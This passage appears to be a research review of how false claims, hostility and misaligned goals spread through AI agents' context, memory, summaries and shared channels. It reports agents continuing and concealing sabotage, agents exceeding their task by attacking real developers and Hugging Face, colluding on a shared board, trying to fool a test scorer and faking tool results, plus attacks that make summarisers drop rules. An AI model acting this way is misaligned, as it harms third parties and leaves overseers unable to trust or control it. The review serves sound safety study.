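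In a long conversation, evidence of this kind would arrive gradually, and much of it would be the model's own words. Fifty turns of role-play, for example, give the model fifty examples of answering in character. A model's internal separation of fact from fiction can reverse within a few turns, which suggests that such changes don't need a very long conversation. But Berczi and colleagues inserted all their facts at once rather than gradually. Most long conversations also include many ordinary assistant answers, and such answers slowed the change of character in their experiments.

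Berczi and colleagues think that examples in the context and further training act on the same underlying "belief" about who is speaking. Results from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cast doubt on this. They found that models trained on harmful data were more misaligned on prompts that resembled that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer. Prompted personas showed no such pattern. Results about trained models may therefore not apply to a character picked up from the context, and vice versa.

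### Continuing sabotage already under way

AI companies increasingly use agents for their own safety research, where a goal picked up from context could do serious damage. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four Claude models for this risk. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes two kinds of test.

In the unprompted test, the model acts as a research agent inside an AI company and completes a whole task, such as adjusting how much autonomy a future model has, without human help. The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatened the continued operation of the model under test. Language models graded the transcripts and people reviewed them. The graders flagged a few cases of sabotage, but the reviewers attributed all of these to grading errors.

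The continuation test works like this:

1. A separate model generates a realistic record of an agent that is sabotaging safety research, including its reasoning and its actions.
2. The researchers cut the record off at various points.
3. They give the part before the cut to the tested model as its own task history, and the model carries on.
4. They check whether the model reveals and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it.

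Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 in none.

These rates apply only when sabotage has already begun. If one record in 10,000 contained sabotage (an invented figure), a 7% continuation rate would add about seven cases per million records. Because the four models differ so much, the rates also give little basis for predicting how later models such as Opus 5 would behave.

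UK AISI also compared what the models wrote in their reasoning with what they told the user. When the inserted history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview is so different. Imitation of the inserted history can't explain the difference alone, because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also continued from records of this kind. It might still contribute to the concealment, since a saboteur's record is likely to include concealment that a model could imitate.

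All the tested models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. They may therefore have behaved better than they would in a real company, which weakens the evidence from the unprompted test in particular.

### Whether a model recognises inserted text

The continuation test presents another model's work as the tested model's own. If the tested model can tell, it may behave differently from how it would after sabotage it had really begun. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call this ability prefill awareness. They measure two things:

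- detection, which is whether the model answers correctly when asked if earlier text was its own
- resistance, which is whether it moves away from what the inserted text implies and back towards its usual answer.

Wang and colleagues used harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful text without noticing that someone else wrote it, which would confuse the measurement. They kept only questions that a model always answered the same way, then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, its current answer or an earlier turn.

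Claude Opus 4.5 detected prefilled text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never disowned its own text. When the prefilled text was reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference about half the time. Detection and resistance were only loosely related, so a model can resist a prefill without recognising it, or follow one it has recognised. Differences in style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended mostly on whether the prefill went against the model's preference.

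Detection of inserted messages seemed much higher when the record showed misaligned conduct. After Opus 4.5 had continued such a record, the researchers asked whether it had written the earlier messages, and it said no 88% of the time. These answers may not reflect recognition, because Opus 4.5 might also deny serious misconduct of its own. The researchers had no real examples with which to check this. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work on a set of programming tasks. In another case, a software tool had added hidden formatting tags to the inserted messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue.

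Models also rarely mention that turns have been replaced. When Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked only for a continuation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the change. But a model that doesn't mention a replacement may still have noticed it and acted on what it noticed.

### How recognition changes the estimate

Let d be the share of sabotage records that the model recognises as someone else's work. Let r₁ be the rate at which it continues those, and r₂ the rate at which it continues the ones it takes for its own. The measured rate is then

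measured rate = d · r₁ + (1 − d) · r₂.

To predict how a model would behave after sabotage it had begun itself, we need r₂.

**The model rejects what it recognises.** If r₁ is zero, then r₂ is the measured rate divided by 1 − d, so the test underestimates r₂. Mythos Preview's 7% would become 14% if d were 50%, and 58% if d were 88%. Opus 4.6's 3% would become 25% if d were 88%. Opus 4.7's 0% would stay at 0%, but if d were high, few of the records behind it would measure r₂.

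The 88% is a poor guide to d. It comes from a different model, which may have disowned the text only because it was bad, and only when asked. Resistance in the preference tests also depended mostly on the position in the inserted text. A model that stops because it objects to sabotage should also object to its own, in which case the measured rate needs no correction. The 58% and 25% figures are therefore closer to worst cases than to estimates.

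**The model plays along.** It may instead treat the record as a story to finish, or assume that whoever inserted the text wants more of it. Then r₁ is higher than r₂, and the test's estimate is too high. In the extreme case, Mythos Preview continues only records that it recognises as inserted, and r₂ is zero. However, a model that role-plays in a test might also role-play during real work. An agent that mistakes a real record for fiction and continues it still damages real research, so role-play is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell real records from fiction.

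The correction also depends on what the estimate is for. When one model takes over a task from another, the history really is another model's work. The model could recognise this in a real handover too, so the measured rate needs no adjustment for d. UK AISI gives this kind of handover as one reason for running the test. The uncertainty about r₂ matters when estimating whether a model would persist in sabotage it had started itself.

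An experimenter could narrow the range by varying d. Wang and colleagues found that inserted text was harder to detect when its writer had imitated examples of the tested model's own answers. The experimenter could therefore compare UK AISI's original records with a version rewritten in the tested model's style. If the model continued the rewritten records more often, recognizing the original text as inserted had probably made it less likely to continue it. If the model continued the rewritten records less often, some of the 7% was probably role-play.

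## Saved notes and summaries that carry errors into later work

The models in UK AISI's continuation test could read everything the earlier agent had done. Agents in ordinary use often can't do this, because the record is too long for the context window or belongs to a session that has ended. Instead, they work from notes saved in an earlier session (persistent memory) or a summary of the older turns. Both are much shorter than the original record, so they necessarily omit some of it.

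Suppose the garden-robot agent saves some notes before its session ends, and the company comes back a week later to ask for a budget. The wrong market figure could then pass through four stages:

| Stage | What the agent has in its context | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The trade website's page, which gives $4.8 billion and no source | Nothing yet |
| Saving | "Garden-robot market: $4.8 billion a year" | The name of the website, the lack of a source, and the fact that nobody checked the figure |
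| Retrieval | The same note, next to the company's preferences | The label that marked the page as tool output |
| Action | A budget for a market of that size | Possibly the figure itself |

If a saved note includes a figure but omits that it came from a vendor, a model that later reads the note can't discount the figure for that reason and may treat it like an official statistic. The note also looks the same whether or not anyone checked the figure, so the model has no particular reason to check it.

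### From a forum post to a saved note

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a false claim gets from one stage to the next. The study used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an always-on personal agent that keeps notes between sessions. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at regular intervals to check sources such as email and news feeds.

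These background checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads during one is still in its context when the user next asks for something. By default, the user sees nothing from a check unless the agent decides to raise an alert. The agent keeps its long-term notes in MEMORY.md, a file that OpenClaw inserts into the system prompt at the start of each session. If the agent saves a stranger's claim from tool output to that file, the claim can appear alongside the standing instructions in later sessions.

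The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and planted false posts on nine subjects. The posts on three subjects recommended a software version with a known security hole, those on another three promoted a fictional financial product with a hidden flaw, and those on the last three cited scientific papers that don't exist. None of the posts contained a command to the agent, so they were not prompt injections. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had one of five personas.

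In the simplest test, the agent read a post during a background check, and the user then asked a related question in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it, the post misled 61% of the agents with a "bold" persona and 17% of those with a "skeptical" one. The average over the five personas was 47%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and one person can fake that agreement by opening several accounts. Giving the agent a web search lowered the average only to 44%, since the agent could skip the search or go on believing the post.

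For the later stages, the user gave the agent some other tasks after the background check and then, in most conditions, asked it to save its notes. The researchers started a new session and asked the related question there. The table shows percentages of runs:

| What the user said about saving | Agent saved the claim | Claim misled the agent in the new session | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
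| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27 | 18 | 11 |
| Save what you've learned today | 40 | 24 | 11 |
| Make sure everything important is saved | 64 | 42 | 22 |
| Review the whole session and save useful findings | 91 | 76 | 42 |

The percentages fit 45 runs per row, one for each combination of persona and subject. In the first row, the control, agents had no saved note and none gave the wrong answer in the new session, so the notes very probably caused the wrong answers in the other rows.

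If only a saved claim can mislead the agent later, then

p(misled) = p(saved) · p(misled | saved).

The four rows in which the user asked for notes add up to 180 runs. The agents saved the claim in 100 of them (about 56%), and it misled them in 72 of those 100. The paper's headline figure of 91% for "routine" saving comes from the most explicit request. After a casual remark, the agents saved the claim about a quarter of the time.

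The last row also lets us compare the saved claim, which misled 76% of agents in a new session, with the original post, which misled only 47% with its moderator and approving comments still in the context. Zhang and colleagues call it "source laundering" when a forum post comes back as the agent's own knowledge. The higher figure is what we would expect if laundering makes a claim more convincing, but it isn't proof. The user had asked for useful findings, so saving the claim also marked it as useful, and the save rates don't separate notes that named the forum from notes that didn't. A direct test would insert the same note with and without the line "from a forum post, not checked".

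In a more realistic version, the agent browsed a forum with 20 posts, only one of them false, and OpenClaw trimmed old tool results from the context as it normally does. Agents then saved the false claim in 31 of 180 runs (17%, down from 56%), and it misled them in 18 of those 31 (58%, down from 72%). The second drop was much smaller and, with only 31 saved claims, could be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents became less likely both to save the claim and to be misled by it once saved, but most of the protection came from agents not saving it.

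These rates are for one small model and the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Developers have since proposed a fix that removes uneventful background checks from the transcript. The fix would keep some, but not all, of the text from background checks out of the context that the agent uses to answer its user.

### Checking a fact before saving it

The false posts were wrong before the agent read them. An agent can also introduce an error when it writes the note, for example by recording that Alice graduated in 2015 when the year in the conversation was 2012.

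Memory systems already filter what they save, usually by scoring each note's relevance, novelty or recency. The two sentences about Alice are equal on all three, so even a filter that works well will treat them the same way. Catching the wrong one requires comparing it with the text it came from.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose a check that does this:

1. A model reads the source text and extracts the facts it might save.
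2. For each fact, the program asks a model to rate how strongly the source supports it, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It asks K times, normally five.
3. The program averages the ratings, s₁ to s_K, and saves the fact only if

(s₁ + … + s_K) / K ≥ 0.7.

Asking five times rather than once makes little difference. On the main model, going from one rating to ten raised the share of saved facts that were true by only one or two percentage points. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the fact with its source.

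Zhang and Li tested the check by pairing every true fact with a false version, so exactly half the facts offered to memory were false. They chose this rate to make the three benchmarks comparable, and it is not an estimate of how often agents save false facts in real use. MemContam is synthetic, while LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam add true and false statements to existing collections of long conversations.

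The table shows results for the main model, Qwen2.5-32B. F1 measures how well the system's answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shares of false facts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Benchmark | F1 when everything is saved | F1 with the check | True facts saved | False facts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam | 0.474 | 0.840 | 100% | 1% |
| LoCoMo-Contam | 0.227 | 0.230 | 58% | 30% |
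| MSC-Contam | 0.338 | 0.356 | 93% | 54% |

On MemContam, the check kept out nearly every falsehood, and answer quality recovered strongly. Zhang and Li treat these results as an upper limit because the source texts are short and clear and some of the false facts openly contradict themselves.

The low F1 scores on the other two benchmarks are weak evidence of damage from false memories. The same system scored only 0.271 on the original LoCoMo conversations, which had no planted falsehoods, so most of the shortfall on LoCoMo-Contam has some other cause. The check also couldn't have raised these scores much, because the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory, and those facts stayed there regardless of the check's result.

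The check was also easier than it would normally be, because the true version of each false statement was already in memory for comparison. It still let through 15 of 50 false statements on LoCoMo-Contam and rejected 21 of 50 true ones, often because the conversation had only implied them. With a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, it let through 8 false statements and rejected 16 true ones.

The number of true facts rejected for each false one depends heavily on the 50% rate of false facts. If only 5% of 1,000 facts were false (an invented figure) and the check performed as Qwen did on LoCoMo-Contam, it would reject 35 of the 50 false facts and 399 of the 950 true ones, or roughly 11 true facts for each false one. The share of false facts in memory would fall from 5% to about 2.7%.

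When the system saved everything on MemContam, the share of false facts stayed at 50% for all 100 turns and F1 levelled off at about 0.45. The false facts kept doing harm, but this result is milder than the "contamination cascade" that Zhang and Li also describe, in which saved errors compound over a long interaction.

The check compares a note only with its source, so it doesn't detect errors in the source itself. The note about the garden-robot market would get full marks because the trade website did give the figure of $4.8 billion. An accurate note of a false forum post would also get full marks.

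### What compaction removes

An agent can lose the source of a claim within a single session too. Compaction replaces a long context with a summary so that the agent can go on working. In OpenClaw and similar programs it goes roughly like this:

1. The program finds that the context is close to the model's limit.
2. In some configurations, a model first picks out anything worth writing to long-term memory.
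3. A model summarises the older turns.
4. The program removes those turns from the context and puts the summary in their place.
5. The agent carries on. When the context fills up again, the summary is itself part of the older text, and a model summarises it along with the rest.

The repetition in step 5 matters because a claim is more likely to survive than its caveats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each summary keeps a claim 98% of the time and keeps the caveat "one website, not checked" 80% of the time. After five compactions, the probability that the claim survives is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, and the probability that the caveat survives is 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33. The agent then has a 58% chance of holding the claim without the caveat. To recover the caveat, which is no longer in its context, the agent would have to reopen the website, and the summary may no longer identify it.

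Compaction can also remove the rules an agent works under. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), agents reliably obeyed standing instructions while they could see them, but compaction sometimes left the instructions out of the summary, and the agents then broke them. Chen argues that models write summaries to keep the task going and treat a standing policy as unimportant detail. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for strict safety norms. A model has probably learned in training not to help with serious harm, but a company's limit on discounts exists only in the context.

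When Chen kept the rules outside the part of the history that the program compacts, which took about 47 tokens, violations fell back to 0%, though the method still failed in some cases. This is fairly good evidence that the missing text caused the violations, since the agents otherwise worked from compacted histories as before. Chen also tested attacks that plant text to make the summariser drop a rule. A fixed attack never worked on one model, but an attack optimised against that model worked 65% of the time.

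### The UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

Summaries may have played a part in a real incident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity tests in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

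In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source software project for part of the challenge. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes the mistake to coincidental matches in keywords and network records. The agent tried to get malicious code into the project and created a second account to vouch for it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

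The mistake lasted a long time. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes parts of AISI's technical report on his blog, describes a 34.5-hour timeline of the run. Alessandro Pignati of the security company NeuralTrust reports that AISI's reviewers read more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs, an average of about 1,700 per run. Agents have to compact their context in runs this long.

Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, also relays the technical report's account of how a model summarised the agent's earlier reasoning and could turn a doubt into a certainty. In Pignati's example, a suspicion that someone might be a real person becomes, a few steps later, a definite belief that the person is part of the simulation. It is more likely that the reasoning weighed both possibilities and the summary kept only one than that the summary just dropped "I suspect", which would have left "this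 is a real person".

On Pignati's account, then, the technical report identifies a way in which summaries could have misled the agent. It doesn't name them as a cause of the attack. The five contributing factors that Pignati lists from it are

- the internet access
- the disabled filters
- the absence of live monitoring
- a faulty task description
- the lack of any explicit limit on what agents could do online.

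AISI gives much the same reasons in its shorter public account and adds the agent's persistence in pursuing its goal, but doesn't mention compaction.

The faulty task description is a better-documented case of a false claim affecting an agent's decisions. In some runs it wrongly ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. The claim came from the people running the test, so the agent had good reason to trust it. But agents also attacked outside targets in some runs where the description was correct, so the false claim can't explain all of the attacks.

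Commentators draw firmer conclusions than AISI. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the disabled filters, which would explain them without a faulty summary. Pignati argues that the agent wasn't confused about where it was, because it correctly identified its targets as real and carried on. He quotes its remark that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". But an agent can believe that GitHub is real and still believe that two of its users are characters in a test, which is apparently what this agent concluded, according to iTnews. AISI called its early evidence on the question mixed.

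In October, AISI (2026) followed up by investigating how the model's alignment contributed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

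These results make a faulty summary less necessary as an explanation, because the model evidently produces the false belief without one. A faulty summary could still add to the problem. If a bad argument leads the agent to conclude that a developer is simulated, and the next summary keeps the conclusion but drops the argument, the agent has no argument left to check in later steps. An experimenter could measure this by restarting a run just after a compaction, many times each with the original summary and with one that restores the earlier doubts, and comparing how often the agent attacks.

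## How one agent's output influences other agents

A faulty summary misleads the agent that goes on working from it. When several agents share a job, an error can also pass from one agent to another through

- messages, in which one agent reports to another or assigns it work
- shared files, such as a document, a code repository or a common memory
- public posts, which any agent that searches the web may read.

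The sender of a message usually knows who will receive it, but nobody can know in advance every agent that will read a repository or a public post. Through any of these channels, an agent may receive a claim without the evidence or doubts behind it, as also happens with saved notes.

### Why agreement may add nothing

Suppose three agents work on the garden-robot memo. The first reads the trade website and enters $4.8 billion in a shared file. The second uses that figure to write the budget, and the third checks the budget against the file. All three agree, but only the first has looked at any evidence. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than agreement among ten vendors' pages that all copied one source.

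Sending each agent to the website separately wouldn't help, because they would all read the same misplaced decimal point. Even with different sources, copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. For numerical estimates with errors of similar size, the effective number of independent estimates is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3 (an invented value), ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 3.3. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so using different models or sources soon helps more than adding further copies.

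### How hostility spread in a simulated discussion

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how one agent's conduct affects later agents. They simulated Reddit-style discussions that began with a human post and continued with agents' replies. In their graph model, each message is a node, and an arrow from message u to message v means that v's author had u in its context. The graph can be a chain, in which each message answers the one before it, or a tree, in which several messages can answer the same one.

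They ran each discussion in two versions:

1. The first agent to reply received a system prompt telling it to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other.
2. All later agents received the same neutral prompt in both versions.
3. The researchers kept everything else the same, including the opening post and the order of replies.
4. A classifier scored the toxicity of each message from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for calling a message toxic.

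The effect of the hostile agent is

Δμ = mean toxicity after a hostile start − mean toxicity after a constructive start.

The means leave out the first agent's own messages, so a positive Δμ reflects a change in the other agents.

Some agents read the discussion itself, while others read a running summary of it. A summary that says only that the discussion has become heated contains no insult and would pass a toxicity filter, but it might still make later messages more toxic. Wang and colleagues call this "memory laundering". They measure it with the sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG), the difference in the next message's toxicity between hostile and constructive runs, counting only summaries with a toxicity score below 0.5.

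The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini in chains, with 200 opening posts:

| What the later agents read | Δμ | SPG |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 0.268 | – |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | – |
| Only the summary | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| The summary and the message they were answering | 0.168 | 0.140 |

Hostility clearly spread to agents that nobody had told to be hostile. It seems to have spread mostly through the messages themselves, because adding a summary to the message barely changed Δμ. The paper's main figure for laundering, 0.140, comes from runs in which agents also read the message they were answering, and that message could have been hostile.

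The summary-only runs isolate the effect of the summary, but in those runs the SPG was eight times as large as Δμ. The two should have been close, because every summary passed the filter and the SPG therefore excluded none of them. The two averages must cover different messages or weight them differently, so the effect of the summary alone could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

Δμ also depended on how the agents were arranged. When agents read both the summary and the message, it was 0.168 in a chain and 0.039 in a tree, where more replies were further from the hostile one.

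### Which controls worked on which channel

Wang and colleagues then compared ways of stopping the spread, using Llama-3.1-8B. An output filter checked each reply after the model had generated it. Transcript control rewrote toxic messages before other agents could read them, and memory control did the same for toxic updates to the summary. The researchers also trained the model further to prefer the replies from the constructive runs. The figures after ± are standard errors:

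| Control | Δμ | SPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 ± 0.015 | 0.015 ± 0.008 |
| Output filter | 0.061 ± 0.010 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |
| Further training | 0.061 ± 0.012 | 0.009 ± 0.006 |
| Transcript control | 0.031 ± 0.007 | 0.005 ± 0.003 |
| Memory control | 0.081 ± 0.013 | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| Transcript and memory control | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Both controls and further training | 0.006 ± 0.003 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |

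Wang and colleagues conclude that transcript control mainly stops open hostility and memory control mainly stops hidden hostility. The results for Δμ support the first conclusion, since transcript control reduced it far more than memory control did. The second is much less certain, because the SPG was less than two standard errors above zero even with no control, and the difference in SPG between the two controls is smaller than its margin of error.

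Their main practical advice is to clean text before summarising it. In the GPT-4o-mini chains, cleaning toxic messages before they entered the discussion and the summary reduced the SPG from 0.140 to less than 0.001, while rewriting the summaries reduced it only to 0.086. This makes sense, because a summariser can't preserve the tone of an insult it never receives. But the first method also cleaned the message that the next agent read directly, and a control designed to keep toxic messages out of only the summary left the SPG at 0.103. Cleaning the discussion itself may therefore matter more than whether the cleaning happens before or after summarising.

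### False claims and their correction

A false claim differs from a hostile tone because a later agent may be able to check it. Suppose that an agent receiving a false claim corrects it with probability c, and that an agent receiving the true version garbles it with probability r. If f is the share of chains in which the claim is currently false, then after the next agent it is

new f = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)r,

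which settles at r / (r + c) however many chains began with the false version. If agents garble 2% of true claims and correct 10% of false ones, about 17% of the chains end up with a false claim. If they correct only 0.5%, the share is 80%. (All these rates are invented.) The chance of correction depends largely on whether later agents have any means of finding out that the claim is false.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents corrected some false beliefs and kept others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined records from OpenAI, which had been running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, the "flag", by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were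 impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages on a shared board.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained this way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one. According to METR, the agents could have received a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

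The agreement of so many agents was poor evidence for the belief, because they had relied on the same paper and about 95% of those in the later attack ran on the same model. The agent that started the board also passed the belief on to a newcomer, which later coordinated much of the work. The belief was hard to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

The agents corrected other mistakes when they had evidence to compare. Their computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, and some agents blamed a shortage of memory. Others then reported restarts when little memory was in use, and agents on the board largely abandoned the idea. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts from very little evidence, others quickly showed that it was wrong. But another agent inferred a regular interval from just two waves and persuaded others to speed up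 their plans before a third. They had already done so by the time the third wave failed to come when predicted and the error became obvious.

These cases show that correction happens but not how often, because METR picked them from a very large record and had no control condition.

### Messages and a shared objective in the Hugging Face attack

The same agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR found that their main aim was to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. The messages may have given the agents a new aim or only helped agents that already shared one.

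METR had an AI model classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
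| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them had a reason related to their own task, and at most 46 mentioned an assignment or a wish to help, so most of the motive probably came from the shared objective.

The agents' messages gave other agents an opportunity to act. Participation on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% after an agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had the same objective before that report, so the objective alone can't explain why so many joined at once.

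The experiments that some agents ran on themselves provide better evidence that messages affected agents' goals. Coordinators recruited agents with little computing budget left to try things that would probably ruin their own runs but might help the others. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it could no longer score anyway and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent then decided in its reasoning to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

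An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. But this agent believed it had already lost most of its chance of scoring, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. One researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so the messages may have triggered an existing tendency to cooperate rather than created a new goal.

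Some agents used other agents' conduct to justify their own. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Messages from other agents could also discourage an agent from acting. One agent asked the board before emailing the owner of a dataset, and dropped the plan when another objected that this would be social engineering. At least one agent decided not to join the attack.

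To measure how much the messages affected the agents' behavior, an experimenter would need to run the same agents with the real board and with a version that left out the posts about Hugging Face, then compare how many attacked. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group. METR also couldn't run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The classification is uncertain too, because METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and did not have time to check these labels carefully.

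### Grok's posts in July 2025

Agents can also influence each other through public posts without trying to coordinate. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A later run of Grok could in principle read what an earlier run had posted.

xAI attributed the episode to a change in the software around the model. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said that outdated code, active for 16 hours, had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, xAI said this led Grok to express "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user". Musk had earlier given a slightly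 different explanation, which PolitiFact reports: Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations put the cause in text that users had written.

Alex Mallen goes further in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He treats the episode as a case of a character trait spreading from one instance of a model to others over the internet, but he gives no evidence that Grok's own posts drove it.

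His explanation is compatible with xAI's, since the "existing" posts that Grok read may have included its own earlier replies or users' quotations of them. But xAI's explanation doesn't require feedback, because if users had written enough extremist posts, each of Grok's replies could have gone wrong independently of the others. A rise in the number of such replies during the day wouldn't prove that there was feedback, because users who noticed the behaviour may have started to provoke it. xAI could test for feedback by removing Grok's own earlier posts from the threads where it had them in context and generating the replies again.

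### Whether misalignment could spread during deployment

Mallen argues that spread of this kind is the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developer in most of what it does. His argument runs as follows:

1. A model with mostly good motives may adopt a bad goal in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious task in the real world. Tests before release can easily miss this.
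2. An agent with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to pass it on, because more agents would then work towards it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a goal that ends with the current task.
3. The goal could reach other instances through shared code, public posts or memory files. A more capable agent might also tamper with the prompts or servers that other instances depend on.
4. The model doesn't need to hide a bad goal throughout training and testing, because it acquires the goal only afterwards. Spread could therefore become possible at a lower level of capability than deception that begins in training.

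Mallen adds that this is "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. An earlier Redwood Research post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, called the risk speculative and said that no clear example existed. Mallen now offers Grok as an example, but the evidence for feedback in that case is weak.

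Whether a rare goal becomes common depends on how many other instances each affected instance goes on to affect. Suppose k instances read what an affected one leaves behind, and each has a probability q of adopting the goal and passing it on. The average number of new cases is then

R = kq.

If R is below 1, each original case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total. With k = 10 and q = 5%, R is 0.5 and the average total is two. With k = 30 and the same q, R is 1.5, and the number of cases can keep growing until something stops it. An agent that deliberately spreads its goal would try to raise both k and q, which is why the second step of Mallen's argument matters.

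Nobody has measured q. The closest figures come from UK AISI, which found that models continued sabotage already under way in 0% to 7% of cases. But those models received the sabotage as their own task history, which probably has a stronger effect than a comment in a shared file. Continuing sabotage is also different from passing the goal on to another instance.

**Secret planning.** Current models would probably give themselves away if they planned in secret, which is one reason to think the risk is low for now. In its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) considers whether unmonitored planning could lead to ways around its security measures. It judges that this seems "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence usually displayed" by the model (quoted in Mallen). Mallen largely agrees, but expects this barrier to disappear soon as models improve. He also objects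 that Anthropic discusses spread in section 5.5.3 but leaves it out of the report's overall assessment of risk. He found no discussion of spread in the comparable documents he checked for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

The Hugging Face attack happened two months after Mallen's post, and it supports parts of both views. METR found that the agents reasoned about hiding from people only rarely and weakly. They still used the board for about five days before Hugging Face shut them out, so a lack of secrecy doesn't guarantee a quick response. On the other hand, their main aim was to pass a test, which is very different from the lasting ambition Mallen has in mind.

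Mallen also argues that if earlier models never tried to spread a goal, this gives a developer only weak evidence that a slightly better one won't, because greater capability is what would make spread possible. He doesn't expect failed attempts to provide much warning either, because an agent that has no good opportunity may not try.

**Observable channels.** Another reason for optimism is that a goal can pass between instances only through something one writes and another reads, at least while the weights stay fixed. In principle, a developer can record and inspect all of that writing. METR's investigation shows that most of it can be inspected after the fact. METR estimates that the transcripts it received contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board.

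However, the investigation took place weeks after the attack, cost about $400,000 in computing credits and depended on AI agents that made mistakes. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. METR also found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, and none of those agents did.

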